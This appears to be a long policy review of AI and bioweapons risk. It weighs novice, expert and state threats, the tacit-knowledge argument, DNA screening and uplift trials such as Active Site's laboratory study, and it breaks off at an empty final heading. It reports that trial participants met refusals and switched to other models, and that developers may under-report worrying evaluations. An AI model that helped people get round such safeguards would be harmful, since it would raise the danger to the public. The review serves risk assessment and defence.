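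Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, explains why controls on information and materials are not enough. Some actors can grow biological material themselves, without a commercial supplier, and others know enough to design a dangerous pathogen without AI. Guerra proposes deterring them in two ways. Early detection and forensic tools that trace an engineered outbreak to its source would make an attacker expect to be caught. Fast vaccines and outbreak response would make an attack seem pointless, which is called deterrence by denial. The response has to be visible to deter anyone, so Guerra wants governments to demonstrate it on natural outbreaks. These measures would do little about the disturbed loner Amodei describes, because Amodei does not expect threats to change such a person's motives.

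The three safeguards that AI developers rely on (refusals, misuse classifiers and limits on model weights) are all forms of blocking. Under RAND's analysis, developers can therefore reasonably guard against novices first, even if they don't believe novices are the largest danger. But a government that left biological defense to the AI companies would have very little protection against other states. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest measures in RAND's broader program would take more than four years to build, and that several would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

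RAND's report offers Hersman and Nelson limited support because it covers only attacks roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse. That excludes the chemical weapons, explosives and non-contagious agents that they say developers neglect, as well as much of what Righetti modeled, where an average epidemic killed 2.5 million people. An attack on RAND's scale probably requires more steps, or harder ones. If so, Sandberg and Nelson's reasoning would point more strongly to capable actors as the larger danger than it does for smaller outbreaks.

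The most advanced work still needs specialists. In August 2026, researchers reported in *Science* that AI models had designed new viruses that infect bacteria. Guerra notes that this took elite scientists, well-equipped laboratories and tests of hundreds of designs, and that models cannot yet design viruses that infect humans.

### The reply from those who put novices first

A defender of the novice-first approach can accept that states are the most capable actors but doubt that they will attack. Biological weapons are hard to aim and may rebound on the country that uses them. In War on the Rocks in February 2026, Junaid Nabi accepts that disgust and these "boomerang risks" have held governments back, but considers that account partly outdated. CNAS judged in 2024 that large-scale state attacks were unlikely in the near term because the weapons are imprecise, despite US concern about the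 capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China.

Mauroni doubts that states need AI at all. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a response to Hersman and Nelson, he argues that a country with a weapons program could do well enough with long-familiar agents, and that an agent nobody had engineered might be harder to trace back to that country. He also thinks an angry loner with a high school education would most likely fail, get caught or choose a gun, and he challenges those who warn of terrorist groups to name one with such ambitions.

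States' restraint in using biological weapons offers limited reassurance, because a government that never uses them can still develop them, and its program can still leak. That restraint could also end. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found no evidence that any state program had directly tried to build a weapon that could threaten human survival. But they warned that mutual deterrence could give states a reason to build one if politics became less stable, and that a war between great powers would add to the pressure.

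The reply to concerns about insiders is that there are few of them and hardly any want to kill. This supports focusing on novices first only if untrained people are more willing to kill, or if they are no more willing but there are enough of them to make up for it. Righetti estimates that there would be enough with strong AI help.

The strongest part of the reply is Righetti's point that AI makes the most difference to people who start with the least. Harvard's Belfer Center says that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are making capabilities once confined to state programs increasingly available to new actors. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which AI helped people with modest scientific backgrounds, though some definitions of a novice would exclude them. Richard Moulange, in *AI designs genomes from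 scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, thinks the biggest boost goes to people in the middle of the skill range, and that the field has concentrated on the wrong actors. If he is right, the person to worry about most may be someone with a few years of training who can follow a model's advice and notice when it is wrong, rather than a disturbed loner or a virologist.

Much of the dispute arises because some people measure the total danger and others measure the danger that AI adds. Experts and states can pose most of the total danger even if novices account for most of what AI adds. A health ministry preparing for an outbreak should care about the total, while an AI company deciding what its model may answer has more reason to care about the added danger, provided it also counts what its best models add for experts.

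### Evidence that would separate the two rankings

The most helpful trials would give novices, science graduates and experienced biologists the same harmless laboratory task, with and without AI, and record where each group stops. If AI helped many more novices finish the task, that would support making them the priority. If novices wrote better plans but still failed at the same point in the laboratory, while trained people worked faster or attempted more, concern should shift toward people with more training. Recording each stage separately would also show whether one step is much harder than the rest, which an overall success rate cannot show.

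Such trials cannot measure intent. Participants in a workshop at CGSR (2026), the security research center of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that the near-total absence of biological attacks has "no good explanation", since technical barriers seemed low and deterrence weak. They suggested that attackers may prefer other weapons or that the taboo may be stronger than people assume. These explanations imply different rankings of the threats. If a taboo holds back governments and scientists but not isolated extremists, easy access to expertise is very dangerous. If most attackers simply find guns and bombs more promising, a better chatbot may make little difference to any of them.

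The workshop summary also discusses whether adversaries' intentions are secrets or mysteries. A secret is something intelligence agencies could uncover, such as a program a government is hiding. A mystery has no answer yet, perhaps because leaders have not decided what they would do in a war. Better intelligence could correct the estimate for states if their intentions are secrets, but would help much less if they are mysteries.

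Hersman and Nelson point out that some of the relevant evidence is split between AI companies, which hold the records of suspicious users, and governments, which hold classified intelligence about states and terrorists. They propose joint teams with security clearances to study both, but Mauroni expects this will never happen. Even the combined evidence would make novices look like a larger share of the problem than they are, because careless beginners are easier to notice in chat logs than professionals.

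The most useful figure for accidents would be the number of infections and escapes per unit of laboratory work, measured before and after laboratories adopt AI. If AI doubled the amount of work and this rate stayed the same, accidents would double. Comparing that increase with the danger from attackers would also require an estimate of how often a laboratory accident causes a pandemic.

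## The case that information is not what stops an attacker

Some scholars of past weapons programs doubt that information is what novices or experts lack, and if it isn't, a model's answers can't help them. These scholars think the hard parts are laboratory skill, teamwork, materials and an organization that learns from its mistakes, none of which a chatbot can provide. If they are right, refusals and misuse classifiers withhold information that is of little value to an attacker.

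### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, has developed this argument in most detail. With a colleague, she interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet weapons programs. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that studies of those programs show that collecting the relevant information and expertise does not guarantee a weapon. Much depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. For example, an experienced biologist may see at a glance that cells are thriving without being able to explain how.

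Her main example comes from the Soviet program. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that the factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of further testing. The factory had trained staff, government money and the designers' own instructions, so better instructions alone would probably not have helped it much.

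Ouagrham-Gormley thinks laboratory tips that someone could write down are only a small part of tacit knowledge. Analysts who expect AI to replace tacit knowledge tend to treat them as all of it. Some skills are so habitual that the people who have them don't know they matter. Other knowledge is spread across a team, so no member has all of it, and most of it is lost when the team breaks up. An organization's habits also affect whether people pass on what they learn. By this account, a person working alone cannot have everything a weapons program needs, however good the advice they get.

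Even very good scientists have needed years to learn bioweapons work. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet laboratory that recruited leading civilian virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them. The recruits still took about five years to learn the work. American bioweapons veterans, who had started with nobody to teach them, told her they had needed around two decades. She also says that skill with one pathogen transfers poorly to another, so a group that switches agents largely starts again.

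One of her interviews may help explain why experts disagree so much about how hard this is. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. He kept thinking of other things the terrorists would have to know, and finally admitted that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists did the same. Experts in forecasting surveys may be giving something like that first answer when they put a single number on a novice's chances.

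However, this history is better evidence about military weapons than about a contagious virus. The Soviet and American programs were meant to produce weapons that an army could store and use, and much of the difficulty came from making them in quantity and keeping them stable. The attacker in Righetti's model wants to start an epidemic, which would need less of that industrial work. Still, the Soviet smallpox program had the same trouble when it moved production to a new site.

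The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* reaches a similar conclusion. Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so anyone developing a weapon faces a long period of trial and error. The article ranks handling skill as a bigger barrier than obtaining materials. It makes an exception for some simpler agents, and it warns against apathy as well as hype.

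In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the evidence published up to December 2024. Every study they found that compared a chatbot with the internet alone reported either no statistically significant advantage or, in Anthropic's case, a "minor uplift" of unclear significance. These studies tested only information-finding and planning, which are early steps, and none followed participants into a laboratory. The review also cited estimates that only about 30,000 people had the necessary skills and access to materials, a third of Righetti's later central figure. The reviewers, some of whom worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biorisk.

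That was a fair reading of results from GPT-4 and Claude 3, but those models are now several generations old. The review's advice to study the whole chain from intention to harm, instead of only a model's knowledge, has aged better. Researchers have since run laboratory trials with novices, which cover part of that chain.

### Money, scientists and repeated failure

People who make this argument cite Aum Shinrikyo more than any other example. Philipp Bleek of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes its biological program as the most extensive found outside a government. The cult had tens of thousands of followers, who donated hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited some of Japan's most talented graduates. Yet all its biological attacks failed. Its attacks killed people only after it turned to chemical weapons, and even the sarin attack on the crowded Tokyo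 subway killed 13 or 14, depending on the account.

In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied these efforts with help from insiders. When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, presented an earlier edition, he explained the difference between the biological and chemical programs. He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, the argument from tacit knowledge is less reassuring about chemical weapons.

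Much of Aum's failure with biological weapons looks organizational. The cult's lead biologist had trained in virology, but its main efforts used bacteria, and Ouagrham-Gormley argues that expertise in one does not carry over to the other. Unlike the Soviet laboratory, the cult also had no veterans to teach its staff. She argues that covert programs usually begin with little relevant expertise and then organize themselves to avoid detection, which makes it harder for their members to learn. She cites Aum as one program where fear of a police visit or an inspection could halt the work and lead members to move equipment or destroy what they had made.

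The Aum case shows that money, degrees and dedication were not enough in the early 1990s, which suggests that a novice with none of them would struggle too. It does not show which missing element mattered most. If Aum's scientists mainly lacked someone who could work out why an experiment had failed, a modern model could have given them some of that help. If they lacked practical laboratory skill, or managers willing to hear bad news, it could have helped much less, because a chatbot can work only from what its users notice and choose to report.

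An AI-assisted successor to Aum looks more worrying than the original for two reasons. First, Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not dissuade Aum. A group like that would have the patience that Amodei suspects most disturbed loners lack, so it could make better use of an AI coach. Second, some of Aum's shortcomings were in planning rather than science. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that studies long-term risks, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out how to carry out its sarin attack. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said in the same article that people understand such operational problems less well than the laboratory work that most AI evaluations test.

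But the case is better evidence about terrorist groups than about lone novices, and Bleek counts only one comparable non-state effort, the 2001 anthrax letters. Batalis puts the number of biological attacks in history at fewer than a couple of dozen, too few to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has held attackers back.

### Past alarm and past complacency

Governments have overestimated terrorists' weapons before. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, wrote in 2026 for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters left the Bush administration preoccupied with the risk that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction. Vice President Cheney traveled with a biohazard suit, and the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons that did not exist.

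The chemical weapons that terrorists made over the next two decades were crude. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and the CIA officer in charge of stopping them recalled that the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not. Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet it made only weak mustard gas. Bergen also compares the biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins with Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub with a semi-automatic weapon, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. The availability of easier weapons may explain why biological attacks are rare just as well as the need for tacit knowledge does.

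Bergen still cautions officials against relaxing, because the same administration had made the opposite mistake a few months earlier. In 2001 its senior officials were so focused on states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda, despite a stream of CIA warnings. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". This caution applies to anyone who would dismiss non-state attackers because they have failed so far, and to critics who want attention moved from individuals to governments.

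His reason for thinking the danger is now real is weaker. He finds today's warnings more credible because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. Those leaders know their models well, but they have no special knowledge of what terrorists can do in a laboratory, and they have a commercial interest in making their products seem powerful. His evidence that militants adopt new tools is better. He cites a July 2026 study in which a Cambridge researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. The study found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though none of that work involved weapons of mass destruction.

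### Controls outside the chatbot

If attackers do not lack advice, controls should go elsewhere. Manheim told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. The most popular alternative is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA online, and suppliers can check both the order and the customer. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) call synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. Their organization, the funder Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

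American suppliers began screening DNA orders voluntarily in the 2000s, after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy with penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

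No federal law requires suppliers to screen orders from private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, were still before Congress in mid-November 2026. NTI wants the next Congress, which meets in January 2027, to pass a single law covering every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

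The gap matters for the lone novice, who is unlikely to hold a federal research grant. For now, screening will stop them only if the supplier chooses to check everyone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, says Kevin Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies to do so. It also reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST, the standards agency that must make the policy work, will get the money it needs.

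Screening also fits the tacit-knowledge argument less well than its popularity suggests. Ouagrham-Gormley says that access to materials is not the main barrier to a biological weapon, a point also made in the Bulletin article. She would make it harder for a program to build expertise and combine its parts. She favors export controls, which force a covert program to make do with mismatched equipment, and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Both would hamper states and organized groups more than a person working at home. Screening makes more sense to people who doubt that skill will remain a barrier, because screening would still work if a model taught a novice everything else.

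Laboratory oversight and public health would help with sources of harm that chatbot safeguards barely address. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a July 2026 White House policy on high-risk research rules out some categories of experiment as too dangerous and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help whether a pandemic began naturally or in a laboratory. However, Transformer reported that the Trump administration had laid off nearly a quarter of the US health department's staff in 2025.

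### A model that coaches

People who worry about AI reply that all these failures happened without AI. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 could already provide information that might have let historical weapons efforts succeed. Ouagrham-Gormley draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar history. Past cases can't settle the disagreement because nobody can test whether a chatbot would have changed their outcomes.

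Models have also moved from supplying facts to helping troubleshoot failed lab work. Götting, whose team built SecureBio's troubleshooting test, was surprised at how well o3 did on it despite having no hands-on experience. He came to suspect that people call such knowledge "tacit" because they can't hold so many scattered pieces of information in mind without years of experience to connect them, while a model can. If he is right, some of the knowledge that seemed impossible to write down was already written, but spread across more papers than one person could read. The introduction to Richard Moulange's interview, *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, says that the reassurance from tacit knowledge held until recently but is now "crumbling".

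Ouagrham-Gormley answers that troubleshooting advice is still written information. A beginner cannot tell when it is wrong, and even correct advice does not give anyone the skill to carry it out or adjust it to local water, equipment and supplies. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, so her objection is strongest for the lone novice and much weaker for a trained scientist. The troubleshooting test doesn't refute her, since its questions describe the problem clearly and a novice might not notice that there is one. But it is evidence against the broader claim that models cannot provide any practical know-how.

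Automation could weaken her case further. Some companies already run "cloud laboratories", where robots carry out experiments that customers order remotely. Transformer judged in early 2026 that complex biological work still had too many steps to automate fully. If that changes, hands-on skill would matter less, and these laboratories would become another place to check customers.

### Observations that would count

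Researchers could test the disagreement with a harmless version of the Stepnogorsk transfer. They would give teams a safe procedure from a laboratory the teams had never visited, some with a model and some without, and see whether the model replaced the visit from the original scientists. If teams with a model got the procedure working much sooner, Ouagrham-Gormley's best historical example would be much weaker evidence. The example would hold for current models too if those teams stalled until someone came to show them. Another year without an attack would do little to bring the two sides closer, because both expect it, and a high score on another written test wouldn't help much either.

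Researchers could also put deliberate errors into the advice for a safe task and count how many beginners noticed them. She predicts they would miss the important ones. If a beginner recovered by asking the model what had gone wrong, that would be evidence against her view.

Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that the US National Academies or the National Institutes of Health follow scientists who use AI in everyday experiments and record where it helps and where they get stuck. This would show how much AI shortens the years of practice professionals need, but would reveal little about people with no training. Evidence about real attackers will probably come from police and intelligence files. If a model had helped people with little training get much further than Aum's scientists before their plot failed, that would be hard to reconcile with her view. Several plots that stalled in the laboratory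 despite months of advice from a capable model would support it.

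## Does a chatbot help an untrained person? The trials

Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether chatbots help beginners with potentially dangerous biology. On written and computer-based tasks, people with a model have usually done several times better than people with only the internet. The benefit has been much smaller in laboratory work. In the largest published laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, very few people in either group finished the work, and having a model did not detectably improve their chances. Developers have since released much stronger models, so neither result reliably shows what a beginner could do today.

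### How an uplift trial works

In a well-designed uplift trial, researchers randomly assign novices to a group with AI models or a control group with only the internet. If novices could choose, the more motivated or capable ones might pick the chatbot, and researchers could mistake the effect of those traits for the model's help. Keeping AI out of the control group now takes some effort, because search engines put AI summaries at the top of their results.

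The choice of novices limits what a trial can show. Results from philosophy graduates are weak evidence about the kind of person the company thresholds describe, and results from biology undergraduates are weak evidence about Amodei's disturbed loner.

The harmless stand-in tasks vary in realism. Written plans and quizzes are easy to collect and mark, but a good plan doesn't show that its writer could carry it out. Laboratory tasks are more realistic, though they usually leave out finding premises, obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Counting only finished products overlooks people who got much further than they would have without AI, while counting partial progress can show a large gain among people who would all have failed in the end. Markers should not know which group the work came from.

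Several of these trials have ended in a null result, meaning that the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. The model may still have had an effect, and the 95% confidence interval gives roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If it runs from half as good to three times as good, the trial has ruled out a tenfold gain but not a doubling. Intervals are wide when a trial has few participants or when few of them succeed. Even a null result with a narrow interval applies only to the models, people, tasks and time limit in that trial.

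### The first studies

In an early exercise in 2023, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues gave MIT students without scientific training an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant answers, which alarmed many people who read about it. But the exercise had no control group using only the internet, so it could not show that the students had learned anything they couldn't have found by searching.

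RAND added that comparison in a red-team study published in January 2024. Small teams with varying levels of expertise played the attacker and planned a hypothetical biological attack, some with one of two models and some with the internet alone. Experts judged how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. The participants used ordinary public versions of the models and complained of refusals, so the null result could partly reflect safeguards rather than a lack of useful knowledge in the models.

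OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 the same month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the students' answers by an average of 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, and their completeness by 0.41. The biologists gained more on both measures. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance.

By the autumn of 2024, companies were judging much stronger models, often without testing any people. OpenAI concluded that its o1-preview model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not enable non-experts to make one, because that takes hands-on skill that a model cannot replace. Righetti replied that the company's tests did not clearly establish this. The tests consisted mostly of questions for the model to answer, and o1-preview did about as well as experts on at least one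 set about laboratory procedures. A poor score would have been reassuring, but because the model scored well, OpenAI's conclusion depended on its general view of laboratory skill, which the tests had not examined.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups of novices to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet averaged 25% of the marks, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as much, or about 63%. In an earlier trial with an older Claude model, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

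The 2.53 figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic disclosed little about the scoring. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight AI companies for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point to the company's threshold for "significant additional risk", which was five times the internet-only score of 25%, or 125%. No model could have crossed that threshold if the highest possible mark was 100%, and Anthropic did not say whether it was. Anthropic also did not publish the marking scheme, so readers can't tell whether a plan that scored 63% lacked a few minor details or an essential step.

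Ho and Berg accept that a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker. But they doubt this explains all the secrecy, since nobody could misuse the range of possible scores. They also point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result creates extra work.

### What a high benchmark score leaves open

Most evidence about models and biology comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. In a June 2025 review, Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

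They rate SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test as the most informative of the common benchmarks. Its questions come from practical problems whose answers are hard to find online, and expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Other benchmarks are further from real work. In one, a model must spot errors that the test's designers inserted into published procedures, although an attacker could look up the correct version.

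A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work probably won't help a novice much, but a high benchmark score doesn't show that a novice could use the model's advice. By mid-2025, models had matched or passed expert scores on most of these benchmarks, so the scores were no longer evidence that models would be of little help to novices.

Ho and Berg found that company evaluations barely addressed the two obstacles that sceptics stress most, physical skill and access to a laboratory. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build a bioweapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evaluations couldn't rule out the danger.

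### Novices at a computer

Later studies tested more novices, gave them more time and better models, and found clear gains on written work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virology procedure when they used a frontier model rather than the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

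Odds are the number of successes for each failure, and the ratio of odds here is bigger than the ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group succeeded, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

The same caution applies to one of the field's most quoted figures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. That is still a large gain, though most of the novices' answers were wrong even with AI.

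The researchers, from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, recruited 57 people and gave them eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models, so the results on those questions come from many answers by very few people. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks, usually one task each, either with or without models. People with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

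AI helped on seven of the eight sets. On the virology troubleshooting test, the novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31%. Experts still scored higher in molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. These comparisons favor the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

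The exception was a long virology exercise, in which the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed the models' advantage in finding it. If so, some of the gain on other tasks may have come from finding the right source quickly. This exercise is also the least reliable of the eight, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

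Novices using AI often did worse than the models did alone. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% without human help, almost twice the score of novices who used AI. Many novices tried to check the models' answers, but they did not always know which ones to trust. They were also overconfident. Those with AI averaged about 45% when they said they were completely certain. Wrong answers matter more in a laboratory than in a quiz, because acting on one can waste weeks of work.

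The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information. Zhang and colleagues did not count refusals, but used AI models and other software to analyze what participants had written. The 89.6% had given no sign of trouble with safeguards, so they could include people who met a refusal and switched to another model without mentioning it. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with its stronger biological safeguards. The result suggests that refusals were a minor nuisance for most of these people in 2025, but it does not measure how often models refused, and it provides little evidence about classifiers.

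### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran the main laboratory trial, with 153 participants, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. None of the 153 had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so as a group they were closer to the person described in the companies' thresholds than to someone with no scientific education.

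Researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using chatbots, then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. Over eight weeks, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone, with safety training but no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI with misuse classifiers switched off, so the trial tested how much models could help a novice without that safeguard.

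The first of the five tasks was accurately handling small amounts of liquid, and the last was measuring genetic material. The three core tasks in between were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which stand in for the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

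Almost everyone had expected more people to succeed. The table compares the results with the success rates the trial's designers assumed when planning it and the forecasts Parry and colleagues collected before the results were known.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Designers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
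| Median forecast of all 77 people surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages represent five successes in the internet-only group and four in the AI group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them, but not with the fivefold gain that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine for a later trial. Hong and colleagues calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

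The result was far from the ten-point gain that Righetti assumed for graduates with an AI coach in the GovAI model. Righetti was also a senior author of the laboratory trial. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% of people completed that task, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in completion rates fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable than the one that includes everyone, because it leaves out people who gave up, who may have been the ones struggling.

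The researchers later combined results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the range includes no benefit, and the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

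A real attacker's work would be harder in some ways. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately instead of completing one whole project. Even so, only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks. But a real attacker might have more than the trial's eight weeks and would probably be more determined. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as the worst case.

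### Why success on paper did not carry over

Part of the gap comes from how the studies counted success. A quiz gives credit for each correct answer, while the laboratory trial's main measure required success at all three core tasks. A model could help people with most of the steps and nearly all of them could still fail to complete all three tasks, which is roughly what happened.

Bad advice was another cause. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reanalyzed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA assembly task, only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method by their last attempt, and only 12 completed the task. Participants had at first seemed to lack mainly practical skill, because 56 of the 60 had apparently asked for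 the right materials. But many had asked for several materials, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones.

So up to 41% of the people who started the hands-on work with a sound plan succeeded, about twice the rate implied by the original figures. These 29 people may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with the same plan. But choosing the materials was done at a computer, where a language model ought to have been most useful, and the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong.

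This supports Ouagrham-Gormley's prediction that beginners would miss errors in a model's advice. It gives less support to her wider case, because developers can improve a model's advice much more easily than anyone can give a beginner years of practice.

More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells without years of practice, though the trial's designers had expected the task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that critics use “tacit knowledge” to cover very different skills. By their estimate, people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They also think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial fits their point about individual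 techniques better than this larger claim, because few participants completed all three core tasks.

Some things are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The novices may also have used the models badly. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although models can comment on images. Benchmarks avoid this problem because experts write the questions and include the right technical terms and relevant details.

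In Active Site's trial, people who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the UK AI Security Institute's own unpublished laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows whether asking more questions helps, because people may ask more when they are stuck, or because they are keen and would have done well anyway. The institute says that novices in its studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, but it does not say how many would have succeeded without one.

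### How far the models have moved

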